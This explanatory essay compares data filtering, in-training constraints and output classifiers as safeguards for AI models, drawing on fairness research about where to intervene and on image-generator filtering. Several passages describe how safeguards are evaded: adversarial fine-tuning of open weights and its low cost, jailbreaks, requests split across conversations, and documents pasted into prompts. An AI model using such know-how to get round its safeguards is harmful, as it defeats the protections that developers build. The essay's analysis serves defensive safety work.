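# Filtering training data, constraining training or filtering outputs to make AI models safe

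## The three places to intervene and how to compare them

A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. That collection includes dangerous material, such as methods for growing pathogens, attack code and abuse. Developers can act at three points to keep a model from knowing or saying such things. Data filtering removes documents or words on a chosen subject before the model trains on them. An in-training constraint changes the training objective, or the updates that training makes to the model, to prevent the model from gaining, keeping or showing an unwanted ability. An output classifier is a separate program that checks requests to the finished model and the model's answers, and blocks the harmful ones. Fairness researchers worked with the same three points earlier and call them pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

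### From raw text to a user's screen

Development starts with collecting and cleaning data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers. Developers remove duplicates and junk from the text they gather and decide what to keep. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A modern training set contains trillions of tokens.

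Data filtering removes documents on an unwanted subject before the model trains on them. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers usually use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to concern that subject. They then drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first checks documents against a list of suspect terms, which takes less compute than the classifier. Most documents pass this check, and only those with several matches go on to the classifier.

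Setting the threshold for any classifier in this field involves some trade-off between recall, the share of target documents that the filter catches, and precision, the share of removed documents that deserved removal. Suppose 1,000 documents in a collection of a million explain how to make nerve agents. A threshold of 0.9 might catch 700 of them and remove 100 harmless documents, giving 70 per cent recall and about 88 per cent precision. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 950 but also remove 9,000 harmless documents, raising recall to 95 per cent and reducing precision to under 10 per cent.

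Next comes pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

If a model gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Each adjustment is called a step.

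Loss can also be used to measure knowledge, because a model that predicts chemistry papers well has probably learned some chemistry. Rathi and Radford (2026) judge their smaller models this way in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Predicting a paper is a different task from answering a question, and they also test their largest models with multiple-choice exams and free-form answers.

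Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not work well as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that rewards the model for declining harmful requests. It changes the model's propensity, or tendency to behave in some way, but may leave its knowledge unchanged.

In-training constraints can enter at either of these stages. Refusal training and unlearning both come late. Unlearning tries to remove specific knowledge from a pretrained model while preserving the rest. Other methods start earlier. *DETER* (2026) describes suppressing a subject during pretraining, using the documents that a filter would have removed.

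Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Output classifiers are part of the product. They are often the same kind of program that filtered the training data, but they have to run faster because a user is waiting. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, suggests a small, fast classifier for live traffic and a slower, stronger one for cleaning data offline.

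Not all researchers divide safeguards into three groups. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, groups data filtering with later training as model-level measures, and monitoring with access control as deployment-level measures. That grouping is sensible for deciding who in a company is responsible for what, but the comparison here needs to distinguish a model that never learned about a subject from one that learned about it and was then trained not to discuss it.

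### A chemistry question at each stage

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a particular nerve agent.

If the developer filtered the data well, the model was trained on plenty of ordinary chemistry but nothing about how to prepare this compound. It may well answer anyway, vaguely or wrongly, because filtering doesn't train it to refuse. After refusal training, the model declines, though its weights may still encode the procedure. Unlearning aims to make a model trained on unfiltered data as ignorant of the procedure as the filtered model. With only an output classifier, the model writes the full answer, the classifier scores it at 0.97 against a threshold of 0.5, and the user sees a notice instead. A check on the request could have stopped the exchange before the model generated anything.

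Now suppose a farm worker asks why a common pesticide is poisonous to people and what to do after a spill. Many pesticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so the chemistry overlaps heavily. The worker should get a good answer, but any of the safeguards could make it worse.

### Served models and open-weight models

The comparison depends heavily on who holds the weights. A served model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer sees the traffic, can close accounts, and can patch or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies once they spread.

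The difference matters most for output classifiers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls filters on inputs and outputs trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, since someone running it at home can leave them out. They can still be worth shipping. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that such add-ons prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other companies something to build on. But against someone determined to misuse an open-weight model, the only safeguards are those the developer built into the data and the weights.

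The two kinds of release overlap somewhat. Some developers let customers fine-tune a served model through a paid interface, which brings back part of the tampering problem, although the developer can still inspect the training examples and screen the answers. Others release a model's weights in stages, first to vetted researchers and later to the public. Once the weights are released, though, a safeguard has to withstand the most capable people who want to remove it. As Tse and colleagues note, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and an ordinary user then only has to download the result.

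We can compare the safeguards in the following cases by asking how well each one survives further training, how much it reduces the model's useful abilities, and how people evade it.

### How well does it survive further training?

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training intended to restore an ability that a safeguard removed or suppressed. Casper and colleagues argue that any safeguard gives way to enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can at best make restoring the ability onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much training it takes to restore the ability.

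Measuring it requires a reference point, and the cleanest one is a matching model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues train models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, some with filtering and one without. The filtered models train again on a little of their remaining text to reach that number. Any large gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on questions about the target should then come from the missing text. For an unlearned model, the reference point is the same model before unlearning.

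*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) defines performance as "recovered" when the filtered model matches the unfiltered one on a given measure. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 60 per cent on a four-choice exam about the target and the filtered model scores 27, barely above guessing. The tester fine-tunes the filtered model and notes how much training it takes to reach 60 per cent. The result is a range because the model is tested only every few hundred steps. The definition is demanding, so a model that has climbed back to 45 per cent has not recovered, though it might already be useful to someone who would misuse it.

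Researchers report the amount in steps, tokens, computation or money, which makes results awkward to compare. A step can cover a few thousand tokens or, in the fine-tuning runs of Maiwald and colleagues, 262,144. Computation is easier to compare across models. A common rule of thumb for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

so fine-tuning a model of 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. With the chip efficiency and the rental price of $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is around three and a half hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, or $14. A number of tokens that sounds formidable can be very cheap.

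Misuse may be harder than a published computation figure suggests, because a misuser also has to find or assemble the training text and know how to run the job. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how far the need for data would hold a misuser back. Misuse may also be easier than the figure suggests, because a test covers only the attempts that the testers thought of, with the settings they tried. A better attempt may need less computation, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the computation needed.

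The topic of the fine-tuning text also matters. If training on unrelated text restores the ability, the safeguard had only hidden knowledge that was still in the weights. If only training on the target documents restores it, the tamperer is teaching the model the subject more or less from scratch.

### What does it cost in useful ability?

A safeguard may damage a model's knowledge of closely related subjects, lower its general ability, or make it refuse harmless requests. A single score can fail to distinguish these losses.

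Damage to subjects closely related to the filtered one is the easiest to overlook. If biology makes up 5 per cent of a broad exam and the biology score drops by 20 points, the overall score drops by only one, which looks like noise. Rathi and Radford therefore measure related subjects separately. They remove medicine as a proxy subject, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and measure loss on medical papers, on biology papers, and on papers from unrelated fields. Higher loss on the biology papers would indicate collateral damage. In the chemistry example, a set of questions about pesticides would serve the same purpose. Filtering may be unable to separate some subjects. Casper and colleagues, for example, consider it an open question whether filtering can remove knowledge of offensive hacking without also removing knowledge of defensive security.

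Wrongly refused requests come mainly from refusal training and output classifiers. Even a low error rate matters because harmless traffic is so much larger than harmful traffic. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand would turn away about 10,000 a day on a service that receives ten million. Data filtering doesn't directly cause refusals, but it can lead the model to give the farm worker a poor answer. These failures are harder to count than refusals because nothing on the screen shows that the answer is poor.

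The stages also differ in how easily a developer can correct a mistake. An output classifier uses computation on every exchange, but the developer can adjust its threshold in minutes. A training-data filter runs only once, but if it removes too much or too little, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and fixing the problem thoroughly means training again.

### How do people get round it?

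A data filter can fail before the model is trained by missing text it was meant to remove. The text may be in a language the classifier handles badly or inside a document about something else, or the filter's threshold may be too lenient. Even if the filter catches all of it, a capable model could piece together a dangerous fact from harmless ones, and researchers do not yet know how often that happens.

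Even a filter that works perfectly can also fail to prevent misuse, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never saw in training. If a user pastes in a paper on nerve agents, or a search tool fetches one, the model regains what the filter removed. Filtering may still help in these cases, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. A fair test of data filtering has to measure what the model can do both with and without the relevant documents in its prompt.

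Users can get past a trained-in restraint by training the model further or by using a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks don't require access to the weights, so they also work on models that users can reach only through a provider's service. The relevant figures are how often jailbreaks succeed and how much effort it takes to find one.

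An output classifier fails when it misses harmful output. It might score a nerve-agent answer 0.4 instead of 0.97 because the answer is in an unfamiliar form, or the user might spread the request over several conversations, none of which looks harmful by itself. A developer that hosts the model may notice the pattern in the logs and retrain the classifier, and the user then has to find another way past it.

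## What fairness research found about where to intervene

Fairness researchers have compared the three stages mostly on models far simpler than a chatbot. A typical model takes a row of data about a person, such as income, debts and past payments, and scores how likely they are to repay a loan. The lender approves everyone whose score passes a threshold. Similar models help courts judge which defendants may reoffend and employers sort job applications.

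Such a model can be about equally accurate for two groups and still treat them very differently. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) describe COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It was right about 67 per cent of black defendants and 69 per cent of white defendants. But it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white reoffenders as low-risk almost twice as often as black reoffenders.

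*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 123 publications that try to make models fairer by changing the data, 212 by changing the training and 56 by adjusting the finished model's predictions.

### One method at each stage

Pre-processing changes the training data. Reweighing does this without deleting anything. Each training example gets a weight that depends on the person's group and outcome, and examples with larger weights count for more in training. Write A for the group and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a borrower who repaid. The weight is

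weight(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a and Y = y)

Suppose a lender has records of two groups of 100 borrowers, and 70 people repaid in one group and 30 in the other. If repayment had nothing to do with group, 50 people in each group would have repaid. The formula gives each of the 70 a weight of 0.71 and each of the 30 a weight of 1.67, so each set counts as 50 people. The weighted data then contain no overall link between group and repayment for the model to learn. Data filtering is like an extreme version of this, in which the unwanted documents get a weight of zero.

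In-processing changes the training itself. A common way is to add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap

Some methods train the model to minimise its prediction loss plus λ times the gap between the groups' error rates. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the gap. Suppose one version of the model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.43 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.42 and 0.435, so training favours the more accurate version. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.50 and 0.455, so training favours the fairer one. Other methods set a hard limit on the gap instead of a penalty.

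Post-processing changes the decisions without changing the data or the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed giving each group its own score threshold. To set the thresholds, a lender needs only the scores, the groups and a record of who repaid their loans, so the method also works on a model that someone else built.

### Equalized odds and its price

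Choosing the thresholds requires a definition of fairness. Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

Ŷ is the lender's decision, with 1 for approval. For y = 1, the formula means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, which is the true positive rate. For y = 0, it means that people who would default have the same chance of approval in both groups, which is the false positive rate. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy both conditions by approving every repayer and nobody else. The same lender could violate demographic parity, an older standard that requires approving the same share of each group even if the groups repay at different rates.

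In a hypothetical example, a lender scores two groups of 100 applicants. In each group 50 people would repay and 50 would default, but the scores are less accurate for group B. With a single threshold of 600, the lender approves 40 of the 50 repayers in group A and 25 of the 50 in group B, along with 10 defaulters from each. The true positive rate is 80 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B. Counting approved repayers and rejected defaulters as correct, the lender gets 145 of 200 decisions right.

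Now the lender lowers group B's threshold to 540. This admits 15 more repayers, which raises group B's true positive rate to 80 per cent, but it also admits 20 more defaulters. Equal opportunity holds, and accuracy falls from 72.5 to 70 per cent.

Equalized odds still doesn't hold, because the lender approves 60 per cent of the defaulters in group B and 20 per cent of those in group A. If the scores predict repayment less well for group B at every threshold, no useful pair of thresholds can fix this. The lender has to put group B's threshold back to 600 and make worse decisions about group A. It could do this by deciding half of group A's applications by score and the other half by a lottery that approves one in five. Accuracy drops to 65 per cent.

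| Rule | Repayers approved (A, B) | Defaulters approved (A, B) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 40, 25 | 10, 10 | 145 of 200 |
| Equal opportunity | 40, 40 | 10, 30 | 140 of 200 |
| Equalized odds | 25, 25 | 10, 10 | 130 of 200 |

The lottery may look absurd, but Hardt and colleagues' method also uses randomness when fixed thresholds can't satisfy equalized odds.

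"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" estimated how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness rules, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 with race as the protected attribute. The hypothetical lender profits from any group of borrowers with a default rate below 18 per cent. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8 per cent, equalized odds 80.2 per cent and demographic parity 69.8 per cent. Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one with the least reliable scores. The order of the results matters more than the exact figures because the calculation counts a default on any of a person's accounts, which is much more common than a default on one new loan.

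Hardt and colleagues also proved that post-processing can be enough. The ideal score is each person's true probability of repaying, given everything in the data. Once the lender knows that score and the person's group, the other details add nothing about repayment. So a rule that uses only the score and the group can do as well as any fair rule that uses all the details. If the score is imperfect, the damage has a limit:

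loss of the corrected model ≤ loss of the best fair model + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of people the two scores put above that threshold, with repayers and defaulters in each group compared separately. If d is 0.02, the corrected model's error rate is at most about 5.7 percentage points higher than that of the best fair model.

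### When correcting afterwards fails

The proof depends on a good score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which post-processing fails badly. Two clues predict whether someone will repay. With one choice of numbers, the person's group gives the correct prediction 95 per cent of the time, and a second clue, such as payment history, does so 90 per cent of the time.

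If the developer trains a model to give yes-or-no answers with as few errors as possible, the model will use group alone, because group is the better clue and adding payment history would never change the answer. Post-processing then has only the group to work with, and it has to ignore the group to treat repayers alike in both groups, so its answers are no better than chance. A model that used payment history alone would have satisfied equalized odds and been right 90 per cent of the time.

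A model that reported probabilities would have avoided this failure. In the group that usually repays, a person with a good payment history would score 0.99 and one with a bad history 0.68. In the other group, the scores would be 0.32 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would separate good histories from bad ones and recover the fair model. Post-processing couldn't do this with the yes-or-no model because its outputs lacked the necessary information.

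Asking for probabilities doesn't always help, though. Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which the developer restricts the model to a few clues, as developers often must when data are limited. The model again keeps the group and drops the payment history. The researchers conclude that a developer generally has to build fairness into training. Their procedure does this and then corrects the result. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable, and propose a looser definition of fairness that makes training feasible.

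### What the comparisons found

How often real models discard the needed information is an empirical question. Some early comparisons couldn't answer it because they left out post-processing. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, built an open benchmark of algorithms, datasets and fairness measures. Many of the measures correlated strongly, so a method that did well on one often did well on others. But the results changed when the researchers split the records differently between training and testing, and they concluded that the interventions might be more brittle than people had thought.

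Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, compared 28 combinations of models and methods on three real and four synthetic datasets. They found that pre-processing and in-processing could improve fairness without a material loss of predictive power. They didn't test post-processing.

Islam and colleagues tested 18 variants of 13 approaches on three datasets, covering pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. Post-processing was generally the fastest. It also held up better when the training data contained errors, while pre-processing and in-processing methods often missed their fairness targets. However, post-processing gave developers less control over the balance between accuracy and fairness because its methods are so simple.

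#### Real policy problems

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested the stages on four practical problems. Three came from their work with governments: finding people in Johnson County, Kansas, who might return to jail and could benefit from mental health support; apartment buildings in San Jose with safety violations; and pupils in El Salvador who might drop out. The fourth used public data on school fundraising projects that might miss their targets. The smallest dataset covered 4,593 buildings and the largest 801,242 pupils.

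In each problem the agency can help only a fixed number of cases, such as 500 people or 10,000 pupils, so it selects the ones with the highest scores. Lamba and colleagues trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later data. They measured precision among the selected cases and whether people who needed help had the same chance of being selected in each group.

Models chosen only for accuracy had disparities of 30 to 100 per cent. Removing the sensitive attribute, such as race, helped somewhat in two problems, made no difference in housing and made the jail model slightly less fair on average. Six ways of resampling the training data gave similarly mixed results. Adding a fairness constraint to training reduced the disparities only slightly in three problems and made them worse in the fourth. Setting a separate threshold for each group consistently improved fairness and eliminated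 the disparities in most cases, with a negligible loss of precision.

The constraint balanced errors around the model's usual cut-off, but the agencies used a much higher one to select a fixed number of cases. Lamba and colleagues blame this mismatch for the constraint's weak results and don't reject in-processing in general. The fixed number also helps to explain why fairness reduced accuracy so little. When many more people need help than an agency can reach, the agency can swap one high-risk person for another and be right just as often.

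#### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more elaborate methods had improved on thresholds. They identified two faults in earlier comparisons. Earlier studies had usually required post-processing to achieve exact equality between groups while allowing other methods a small gap. The studies had also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better just because it started from a better model.

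Cruz and Hardt address the second fault with a method they call unprocessing. To see how good the underlying scores of a model trained to be fair are, they choose new thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set a threshold for each group, repeating this for every permitted gap between groups, from exact equality upwards.

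Each of the 11 evaluations, which drew on six datasets, compared 1,000 models, made up of 20 combinations of model and fairness method with 50 settings of each. Five of the datasets came from a US census survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, with tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. In every evaluation, applying thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Training with one in-processing method also took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

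This is strong evidence for post-processing, but earlier interventions can still help. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had used a pre-processing or in-processing method. Those methods helped by producing better scores, possibly because they used more computation. Cruz and Hardt studied only tabular data and left images and text for later work. They suggest that their models come close to the ideal score on tabular data, which would explain why the failures Woodworth and colleagues described didn't appear.

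*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It estimates the best possible trade-off between fairness and accuracy on each dataset and finds that leading methods are already close to it. That leaves little room for a new intervention to improve the trade-off on the same data.

#### Where thresholds do less well

*Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues, 2023) complicates the case for thresholds. It reviews earlier comparisons and finds that no single method works everywhere and that some studies favour pre-processing.

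A practical objection to group thresholds is that the lender must know each applicant's group when making the decision. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), Hsu, Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn point out that companies often lack this data and that the law on using it is unclear. In-processing may need group data only during training. However, the LinkedIn researchers consider post-processing easier to attach to many models and easier to explain. Benítez-Peña and colleagues object that separate thresholds can give two very similar people different answers because they belong to different groups.

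A fairness method can also become less effective when the data changes after training. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) describes a test on synthetic data in which the link between group and outcome was a tenth as strong as in the training data. In-processing alone left an unfairness of 0.108. Adjusting the training data before in-processing, to account for the change, reduced it to 0.003.

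#### Combining interventions

A developer could intervene at all three stages. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine single interventions and 50 combinations of two or three on four standard datasets. They used the same simple model for every test and repeated each test on three random splits of the data.

Models with more interventions were generally fairer. The share of group-fairness measures with a gap below one percentage point rose from 2 per cent with no intervention to 12 per cent with three. But three interventions beat two on fairness only half the time, and did worse on accuracy measures 75 per cent of the time.

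Performance fell most for the groups that the methods were meant to help. As interventions accumulated, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 69 to 61 per cent for privileged groups and from 63 to 49 per cent for unprivileged ones. On one dataset, 13 interventions narrowed the gap between groups in false negatives (people wrongly denied a favourable prediction), but ten of them raised the rate of these errors for at least one group. The lottery in the lending example also narrows a gap by making decisions worse.

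#### Newer benchmarks

Much of this literature uses the same few datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) names COMPAS, Adult Income and German Credit as the usual choices. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of serious flaws in how its data were gathered, and German Credit partly because it has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975.

Recent benchmarks are broader. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies one post-processing method to eight evaluations, including lending, law school and student performance data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) runs seven methods and a baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, five times each, to see how much the choice of data affects the results. *ABCFair* (2024) addresses the problem that recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. It includes data with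 two sets of labels, so researchers can train a model on the more biased set and test it on the less biased one.

### Does any of this apply to safety?

If the fairness results carried over completely, developers should train the best model they can on all the data and filter its outputs with a good classifier, which is the counterpart of post-processing. But post-processing succeeded in fairness under particular conditions, and those conditions may not hold for dangerous subjects.

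#### The information stays in the model

Setting thresholds on a model's score works well because the score keeps all the useful information. Keeping that information is harmless in lending, because an applicant receives only a yes or a no and can't extract anything else. A chatbot trained on unfiltered data still contains instructions for making a nerve agent when a classifier blocks the answer, so a user may be able to extract them.

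Judging from the fairness results, an output classifier should reduce useful ability less than data filtering or unlearning, because the model keeps its information about pesticides and other neighbouring subjects. Its failures should also be worse, because someone who gets past the classifier can get the whole procedure from the model, whereas a model trained on filtered data may contain little of it even if its refusals are bypassed.

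Woodworth and colleagues' example suggests a limit even to the first prediction. Post-processing can choose only among the options the model produces. Suppose a model answers the farm worker's question about pesticide poisoning with a useful explanation and a dangerous detail in the same paragraph. A classifier that can only pass or block the answer has to release both or withhold both, whereas training could teach the model to give only the explanation.

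#### The deployer controls the last step

Nagireddy and colleagues recommend choosing where to intervene based on whether the developer can access the training data, the training process or only the predictions. A loan applicant cannot move the lender's approval threshold, but in safety the developer also has to consider what an adversary can access.

Much of the fairness argument for intervening at the last step still applies to served models. For open-weight models, developers can intervene only in the data and the training, and fairness research is a poor guide because it deals with cases like lending, where applicants can't retrain the bank's model as users of open weights can. The comparisons above measured accuracy and fairness but not tamper resistance, so a method that came last in Cruz and Hardt's tests could still be the best available for published weights.

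#### Averages and rare failures

Equalized odds is a condition on group averages. If a lender approves 80 per cent of repayers in both groups, the definition doesn't restrict which repayers it rejects, so the lender could even choose them by lottery.

Refusing requests at random would be a terrible safeguard for weapons knowledge, because a user can ask again. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful answer in a hundred, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can close an account long before the hundredth. But an average error rate that would be excellent in a fairness study can still leave a weak defence against a persistent user.

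The fairness findings should carry over better to safety problems that are mainly about how often a model does something harmful than to keeping it from giving out a single dangerous recipe. For instance, a company that wants its chatbot to insult fewer people may care mainly about the overall rate of insults.

#### People who search for the gap

Islam and colleagues found that post-processing was robust to errors in the data. Handling such errors is much easier than handling an intelligent opponent, because the people in a fairness dataset don't rewrite their records to defeat the model.

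The results on changing conditions may be more relevant. Lamba and colleagues' constraint worked near one cut-off but failed when the agencies used another. By analogy, a constraint applied during training should work best on the kinds of request the developer trained it on and less well on unfamiliar ones, which a jailbreak would use. Output classifiers could have the same weakness, since developers fit them to past examples too. The fairness evidence doesn't show which would weaken faster.

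#### Removing the data

Experience with removing sensitive attributes looks discouraging for data filtering. Deleting race from a table often fails because other columns still reveal it. Hardt and colleagues call such columns redundant encodings. A language model might likewise learn a filtered subject from harmless texts on related subjects.

But guessing which of two groups a person belongs to takes only a few correlated facts, while working out a long laboratory procedure from general chemistry takes much more. By this analogy, filtering should work better against detailed, specialised knowledge than against a broad ability that draws on many subjects. Results should also vary by subject, as they did across Lamba and colleagues' four problems. A safety filter can also create a fairness problem, as when filtering an image generator's training pictures makes it show fewer women.

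#### Adding more layers

If Ghai and colleagues' results also apply to safety, a second safeguard will often be worth having and a third will mostly add drawbacks. But the interventions in their experiments were all meant to reduce the same kinds of gap on the same data, whereas safeguards for a chatbot can cover different routes to the same harm. Data filtering still has some effect when a user has the model's weights, and an output classifier can catch an answer that the model assembled from a paper pasted into the prompt. A third layer could therefore help more with safety than it did with fairness, though the farm worker might still get a worse answer with each added layer.

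## Image generators trained on filtered pictures

In 2022 OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator. The filter reduced explicit output, but it also removed a larger share of the pictures of women than of men. OpenAI corrected this imbalance with a method from fairness research.

An image generator of this kind has two main parts. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers, and an image model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits those numbers. The image model learns to do this from captioned pictures, and DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of them.

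### How the DALL·E 2 filters changed the balance of men and women

OpenAI's June 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built its filters. Staff defined each category, collected a few hundred examples that fitted and a few hundred that didn't, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifier in rounds. People checked the pictures it flagged, which reduced false alarms. To find pictures it missed, OpenAI took violent and sexual examples that the classifier tended to get wrong, searched the whole collection for similar pictures, and had people label them.

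OpenAI set the threshold to favour recall over precision. It reasoned that it could always teach a model more later, whereas making a model forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not break the company's content policy.

OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered copy produced almost only images of men. OpenAI suspected this was because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers might be biased.

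The filters used only the pictures, so OpenAI could use the captions to measure what they had removed. The word "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, there would now be about 91 uses of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That shift is modest compared with the change in images of chief executives, which suggests that an average over the whole dataset can understate the effect on a particular prompt.

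### Weighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI explains its correction with an example about cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset is half cat pictures and half dog pictures, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats, so the model will generate too many cats. Counting each dog picture twice in the training loss restores the balance.

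Real pictures don't come with a label for every feature that a filter might disturb. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, had solved a similar problem for a large biased dataset and a small reference dataset with a better balance. Their weight for a picture x is a density ratio, which compares how common such pictures are in the two datasets:

weight(x) = p_reference(x) / p_biased(x)

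Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The developer shows it equal numbers of pictures from both datasets and trains it to guess where each one came from. If it guesses well, Bayes' rule gives the ratio. OpenAI used its own unfiltered data as the reference, so the weight became

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

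If the classifier gives a picture an 80 per cent probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the example with pets, the classifier would give dogs a probability of 0.6 and cats about 0.43. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

The classifier must not be too accurate. A perfect one would identify every removed picture, so all the surviving pictures would get the same weight (0.95 if the filter had removed 5 per cent) and the weighting would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could pick up broad categories but could not classify individual pictures with certainty.

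With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within 1 per cent of their original levels. OpenAI also fine-tuned its filtered model with the weights, and the model then responded to the biased prompts much more like the unfiltered model. This is the same reweighing used for loan records, except that the weights are estimated instead of counted. It restores the original balance, including the bias towards male chief executives, but it can't bring back a subject that the filter removed completely.

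Developers later loosened some of these filters. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the adult-content filter for version 2.0 had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company relaxed the filter within weeks and trained the model further. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against pictures of women. OpenAI also added classifiers for prompts and finished images. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) still lists data filtering among the company's safety measures.

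### How much does unsafe training data matter?

The DALL·E 2 post gives no figure for how much filtering reduced explicit output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training the same generator repeatedly on data with different shares of unsafe pictures. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators and provided some of the computing power.

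The generator has 1.2 billion weights and uses a ready-made text encoder. Its training data was 7.94 million AI-generated pictures from public collections. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled 96,000 (1.2 per cent) as unsafe in one of nine categories, including violence, nudity, weapons, self-harm and disasters. The researchers removed these pictures for one model and repeated them for others, so that they made up 5 or 9.6 per cent of the data. Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

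| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with repeats | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
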